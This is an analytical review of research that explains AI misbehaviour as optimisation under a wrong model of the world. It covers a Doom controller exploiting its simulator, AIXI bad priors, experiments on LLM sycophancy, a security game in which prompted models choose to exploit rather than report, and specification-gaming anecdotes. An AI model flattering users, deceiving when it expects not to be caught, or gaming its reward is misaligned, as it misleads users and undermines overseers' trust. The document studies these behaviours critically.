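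They also tested whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs. Before comparing pairs of driving videos, some participants saw a car drive well, others saw it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest saw neither. Each group had 46 people after exclusions. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but neither group differed reliably from the third. The effect was small, and the analysis used only answers in which people were extremely confident. The crash group described the car as less safe, which suggests that their beliefs about it had changed, but watching a crash might also have made them value safety more, whatever they thought of the car's abilities.

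Developers can also try to correct such beliefs instead of modelling them. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about an agent's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour at intervals during training.

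## Whether the account fits artificial agents

A programmer can build an agent that contains an explicit model of its world and chooses whichever action is best according to that model. If the model is wrong, the agent is a wrong-model optimiser by construction, and anyone can inspect the program to find the error. Developers train a language model to produce certain outputs, but nobody writes a model of the world into it or programs it to plan with one. The claim that a language model is a wrong-model optimiser is therefore a hypothesis about its behaviour, as the same claim is for a monkey.

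### A controller trained in its own simulator

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent of the first kind to play Take Cover, a scenario in the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters throw from the far end of a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

The agent had three parts. One neural network compressed each picture into 64 numbers. A second network, trained on 10,000 games of random play, used what had happened so far and the player's action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Its predictions were probabilities, so a program could draw one outcome at each step and run the network as a simulated game. The third part, a controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers, chose the actions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller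 entirely inside the simulated game, then tested it in the real one.

In early attempts, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in Doom. The simulator was reliable only in situations like those reached by random play, and training drew the controller towards other situations where the simulator wrongly predicted survival. The controller could also read the simulator's internal memory, which made such errors easier to find.

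Ha and Schmidhuber made the errors harder to exploit by raising the simulator's *temperature*, which sets how random its outcomes are.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, so the controller learned nothing useful and did no better in the real game than random play, which scores about 210. Its simulated score exceeded its real one by 1,893. This is the same kind of gap as the mistaken forager's, which expects 8 and gets 4.

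At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was more dangerous than the real game. Controllers trained at that temperature did better in the real game than controllers trained at a temperature of 1, where the simulator used the probabilities it had learned. Deliberately making the simulator too random made up for some of its accidental errors. The simulator also often got the number of monsters wrong, but the controller still learned to dodge. However, Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by testing controllers in the real game.

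They also proposed a more general remedy, which is to let the trained controller play the real game, add the new recordings to the data, retrain the simulator and repeat. Their own tasks were simple enough not to need this. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the Doom case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research. They say flaws of this kind still matter because developers increasingly train agents in learned simulators.

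An agent can contain a predictive model without optimising under it. Ha and Schmidhuber built a predictive network for a car-racing game but trained the controller in the game itself. The controller used the network's internal state as an extra input, which raised its average score from 632 to 906. Errors in the predictions could make that input less useful, but the controller could not earn reward for tricks that failed in the game.

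### A prior that prevents its own correction

Retraining on new data helps only if the agent visits the situations where its model is wrong. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that even an ideal reasoner may never visit those situations. The paper studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some prior probability to every environment a computer could simulate, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. If the real world is one of those environments, AIXI's model is not misspecified.

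A bad prior can nevertheless keep AIXI following almost any routine π forever. Let ξ be an ordinary mixture of possible environments. Leike and Hutter construct another environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They then give the agent a prior under which, for some small number ε, the probabilities are

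$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad P(\xi) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose an agent can earn at most 1. Departing from the routine earns nothing if ν is true, so the agent expects a departure to earn at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. It therefore keeps to the routine as long as it expects the routine to earn more than ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure would earn nothing, and it will stick to any routine that it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum.

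Following the routine never changes these probabilities, because ν and ξ predict the same observations until the agent departs from the routine. A forager with a prior like this might believe that no box will ever hold food again if it waits longer than a minute. It would open its box after one minute on every visit and never find out that it was wrong, even though the truth was among its hypotheses. This is a more extreme version of the diner who never returns to a good restaurant.

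According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a bad prior can make AIXI get stuck on any slot machine that pays out at all, even if a better one is available. When AIXI has to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, a bad prior can make it right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Leike and Hutter designed their prior to cause trouble, and nobody would choose it for a real agent. But a milder form of the problem affects every prior of this kind, because an agent that only maximises expected reward does not explore enough to be sure of eventually behaving optimally. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as though it were true. With ε at 0.01, the agent would pick ξ about one time in a hundred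 and might then depart from its routine. Any reward it received afterwards would refute ν, but if ν were true, departing from the routine would cause the disaster that ν predicts.

### Whether capable agents must contain a model

The wrong-model account fits a trained agent most naturally if the agent contains some model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that every sufficiently capable agent does. Their proof covers agents that can see the full state of their world and pursue whatever goal they are given. If such an agent does nearly as well as possible on a large set of simple goals, including some that take several steps, its policy contains a predictive model of the world. They also give algorithms for extracting that model from the agent's policy and goals, whereas methods of reward inference usually work out the goals from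 the policy and the model.

Suppose, for example, that the one-box forager will make ten more visits, opening the box after one minute each time, and an experimenter lets it choose between two goals: finding food at least k times, or fewer than k times. A forager that knows p is 0.5 chooses "at least" if k is 5 or lower and "fewer" if k is 6 or higher. A forager that believes p is 0.9 chooses "at least" for every k up to and including 9. The experimenter can therefore roughly infer what a forager believes about p from the value of k at which it switches.

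When k is 9, however, the forager that believes p is 0.9 achieves its goal only about 1% of the time. This is far below the best possible performance, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem guarantees that an agent has a model only to the extent that the agent is competent, and a competent agent's model must be roughly accurate. The theorem therefore supports the view that capable agents have models but gives no reason to expect those models to be wrong. It also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent calculates with it.

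The original theorem covers only agents that see the full state, which excludes a language model because it cannot see the thoughts of the person it is talking to. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of the state. But a theorist still has to propose a specific false assumption to predict a particular mistake.

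### Sycophancy as the best response to a false model

Xu and colleagues propose such assumptions to explain why language models flatter, invent facts and deceive. In their account of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, an agent hears a false statement and either agrees with it or corrects it. The user approves with probability $p_S$ if the agent agrees and $p_H$ if it corrects. The agent wrongly assumes that these two probabilities add up to one. If it believes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ, it must believe that correcting wins approval with probability 1−θ, which rules out a user who likes both answers or neither.

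If the agent agrees in a share $\pi_S$ of conversations, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

$$\theta^* = \pi_S\,p_S + (1-\pi_S)(1-p_H),$$

and it prefers to agree whenever θ* is above 0.5. Approval of an agreement and disapproval of a correction both count as evidence for agreeing.

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | θ* if it always agrees | θ* if it always corrects | Long-run behaviour |
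|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 0.3 | 0.2 | Corrects |
| 80% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.7 | Agrees |
| 70% | 90% | 0.7 | 0.1 | Can settle on either |
| 20% | 30% | 0.2 | 0.7 | Keeps switching |

When users usually approve of both answers, each answer produces evidence that supports it, so each is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. When users usually disapprove of both, each answer makes the other look better, so neither is an equilibrium, but both are still rationalizable, meaning that the theory allows both to persist. An agent that knew the true probabilities would correct the user in every row except the second. For the agent with the false model, sycophancy is ruled out only when approval is above 50% for correcting and below 50% for agreeing.

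Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to *hallucination*, in which a language model confidently states something false. They replace agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a less polished truth. The agent then mistakenly treats fluency and accuracy as opposite ends of one scale.

### The experiment on approval

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six language models: two versions of Qwen and one model each from the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 families. Each model received statements such as "I think the earth is flat, right?" and had to choose between AGREE and CORRECT. The researchers instructed it to maximise a user satisfaction score of 0 or 1 and to look at its history to see what earned that score.

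Xu and colleagues varied the two approval probabilities over a grid of 100 combinations. For each combination, a model answered 50 questions in a row while the prompt showed its ten most recent choices and scores. They ran every combination ten times and measured how often the model agreed, and how often it switched answers, over the final ten questions.

All six models behaved much as the theory predicts. They reliably corrected the user when corrections usually earned approval and agreement usually did not. When correcting and agreeing both usually earned approval, the results varied widely, and models often got stuck on agreeing. When both usually failed to earn approval, the models switched between them most often.

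Xu and colleagues compare these results only with an agent that knows both probabilities from the start. That agent and the one with the false model behave identically over about half the grid, where one answer usually earns approval and the other usually does not. The evidence for a false model therefore has to come from the other half, where the informed agent's behaviour matches the results poorly.

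Adding noise to the informed agent does not solve the problem. Under the Boltzmann rule, its choices would depend only on the difference between the two approval probabilities. It would switch equally often whether both answers earned approval 80% or 20% of the time, but the real models switched more when approval was rare. Randomness in the models' own output was also small. A language model gives each possible next word a score and normally chooses by the Boltzmann rule, with a temperature equal to 1/β. Xu and colleagues set this temperature to 0.1, which makes a word about 22,000 times as likely as one that scores a point lower. They found similar patterns at 0.5.

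A learner without the false assumption could also produce the same patterns. Suppose an agent separately estimates the chances that agreeing and correcting will earn approval, starts with both at 50%, remembers only ten rounds and always gives the answer with the higher estimate. If it has agreed ten times and earned approval seven times, its estimate for agreeing is 8/12, or 67%. Its estimate for correcting is still 50%, so it goes on agreeing, even if correcting would earn approval 90% of the time. If only two of the ten agreements earned approval, its estimate for agreeing falls to 25% and it switches to correcting. This agent's hypotheses include the truth, but it goes wrong because it does not explore and soon forgets.

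Even the simple win-stay, lose-switch rule predicts the most switching when both answers usually fail. An agent that follows it switches on 80% of rounds if both answers earn approval 20% of the time, and on 20% of rounds if both earn it 80% of the time. Xu and colleagues' agent would follow this rule if it remembered only one round, because it treats a failure of one answer as a success for the other.

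The experiment is therefore good evidence against an agent that knows the odds, with or without noise, but it cannot distinguish a false belief about approval from a short memory. A researcher could separate the two by writing the history instead of letting the model create it. Suppose the history contains 16 agreements, 11 of them approved, and four corrections, all approved. An agent that estimates the two probabilities separately gets 67% for agreeing and 83% for correcting, so it corrects the user. Xu and colleagues' agent counts 11 of the 20 rounds in favour of agreeing, so it agrees.

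Xu and colleagues say that training gives language models a prior that confuses satisfaction with agreement, but they assume this prior rather than measure it. In their experiment, the models adapted only to the history in the prompt, and their parameters did not change as they would in training. Xu and colleagues justify this by citing research that treats such adaptation as a form of Bayesian updating, but the experiment does not show that sycophancy arises this way in training. It also did not test fluent falsehoods, so it offers no direct evidence on hallucination.

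### Beliefs written into a prompt

Xu and colleagues propose that *strategic deception*, where an agent chooses to deceive despite the risk of being caught, comes from a false belief about that risk. They tested the idea in a security game. A model that chose EXPLOIT gained 100 if it went unnoticed and lost 100 if the system caught it, while REPORT always earned 10. If the chance of being caught is θ, the expected payoff of EXPLOIT is 100 − 200θ, so REPORT is better when θ is above 0.45.

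In the theory, the agent can consider only values of θ within a range. If that range lies entirely below 0.45, the agent will keep exploiting however often the system catches it, because its estimate of θ cannot rise above the top of the range. If the range lies entirely above 0.45, the agent always reports. If the range includes values on both sides of 0.45, an honest agent may stay honest because it never tests its belief that θ is above 0.45, but the theory does not rule out deception.

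Xu and colleagues created these three types of agent by writing the beliefs into the prompt. They told the overconfident agent that it was a hacker who put the risk below 10% and rarely changed that view, even after failures. They told the pessimistic agent that it was a cautious security researcher who put the risk above 90%. They told the third agent to estimate the risk from its record but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. They then varied the real risk from 0% to 100%.

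The overconfident agents exploited nearly every time, even when the system always caught them, while the pessimistic agents almost never did, even when there was no risk. The third type exploited less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely once it passed 45%.

These results show that the models followed their instructions, which is weak evidence that they held the beliefs. Xu and colleagues did not ask the models to estimate their chance of being caught. The pessimistic prompt also included the sentence "Safety is your highest priority", which sets a goal, so the prompt may have worked without changing any beliefs about risk. Changing the payoffs would have been a better test. If a successful exploit earned 20 instead of 100, an agent that put the risk at 10% would value exploiting at 8 and choose to report, while a model only playing the part of a hacker might still exploit.

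The third agent's behaviour does not require a false model either. Its range includes the true risk whenever that risk is between 10% and 60%. With a full memory, it could not exploit for long when the risk was above 45%, because it would learn that reporting was better. But each agent saw only its last ten rounds. After ten honest rounds, the agent had no record of exploiting being dangerous, so it might exploit again.

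Xu and colleagues conclude that designing an AI system's beliefs, which they call *subjective model engineering*, is a "necessary condition for robust alignment". But their own analysis describes how rewards can also make an agent safe. The sycophantic agent becomes honest, even though its model is still wrong, if users or developers approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. Xu and colleagues call this brittle because the rewards may differ in a new setting. That is a reason to prefer changing beliefs, but it does not make doing so necessary. In the security game, an agent with accurate beliefs would also report whenever the risk was above 45%.

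Whether changing an agent's beliefs stops it from exploiting also depends on the rewards. An agent that puts the risk at 90% will still exploit if success is worth more than 1,000, because 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 100 equals the 10 it gets for reporting. An agent whose estimate of the risk cannot rise above 10% will stop exploiting at that limit if the penalty is greater than 800. In Xu and colleagues' formula, deception depends on both the agent's beliefs and the size of penalties, although they state that it depends on beliefs rather than penalties.

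The pessimistic agent also optimises under a wrong model when the real risk is low. With no risk, it gives up 90 points per round by reporting. A developer would welcome that loss in this game, but an agent that could never believe a risk was low might also refuse to do useful things that are safe.

### False belief, wrong goal or noise

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that language models can seem irrational because people judge them by measures that differ from their training goals. Sycophancy may be an example. If the people who rate answers approve of agreement more often than correction, a model trained to win approval does best by agreeing, even if it has no false belief. A false belief is needed to explain sycophancy only if raters prefer corrections and the model still agrees. Deciding between the two explanations requires knowing how often raters approve of agreement and of correction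 in real training, which Xu and colleagues do not measure.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case that shows a pure mismatch of goals. Researchers rewarded teams of agents for winning small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The rewards rose steadily, but when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents were running out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. These agents earned the reward they were trained to earn, but not in the way the researchers intended. In contrast, the Doom controller trained at the lowest temperature did badly even by the measure it was trained on, since it lasted only 193 steps in the real game.

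These explanations should be easier to separate in language models than in animals. A researcher can give a model exactly the same input many times with no memory of earlier attempts, which Drugowitsch and colleagues could only approximate by secretly repeating their card sequences. Errors that change from one attempt to the next come from the random choice of words, while errors that recur need another explanation. The researcher can then add the true facts to the prompt. As with the mistaken forager and the impatient one, the correction should change the answer only if a false belief caused it. This test is imperfect because a model may ignore the new facts or treat them as a hint about which answer the researcher wants.

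Whether an agent has a wrong model can also depend on the world in which it is judged. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The seekers learned to climb onto boxes and surf over to the hiders, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when off the ground. Surfing was a good move in that playground, but the same seekers would fail in one with realistic physics, where an observer could describe them as believing that boxes can be surfed.

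Such a description can work even for an object that has no model. In another of the cases, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25 kilohertz. The program tried many designs and kept those that scored best. The winning circuit was a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. One could say that it optimised its output under the assumption that there would always be a computer in the room. This would correctly predict that it would fail in a room without one, even though the circuit has no beliefs and makes no predictions.
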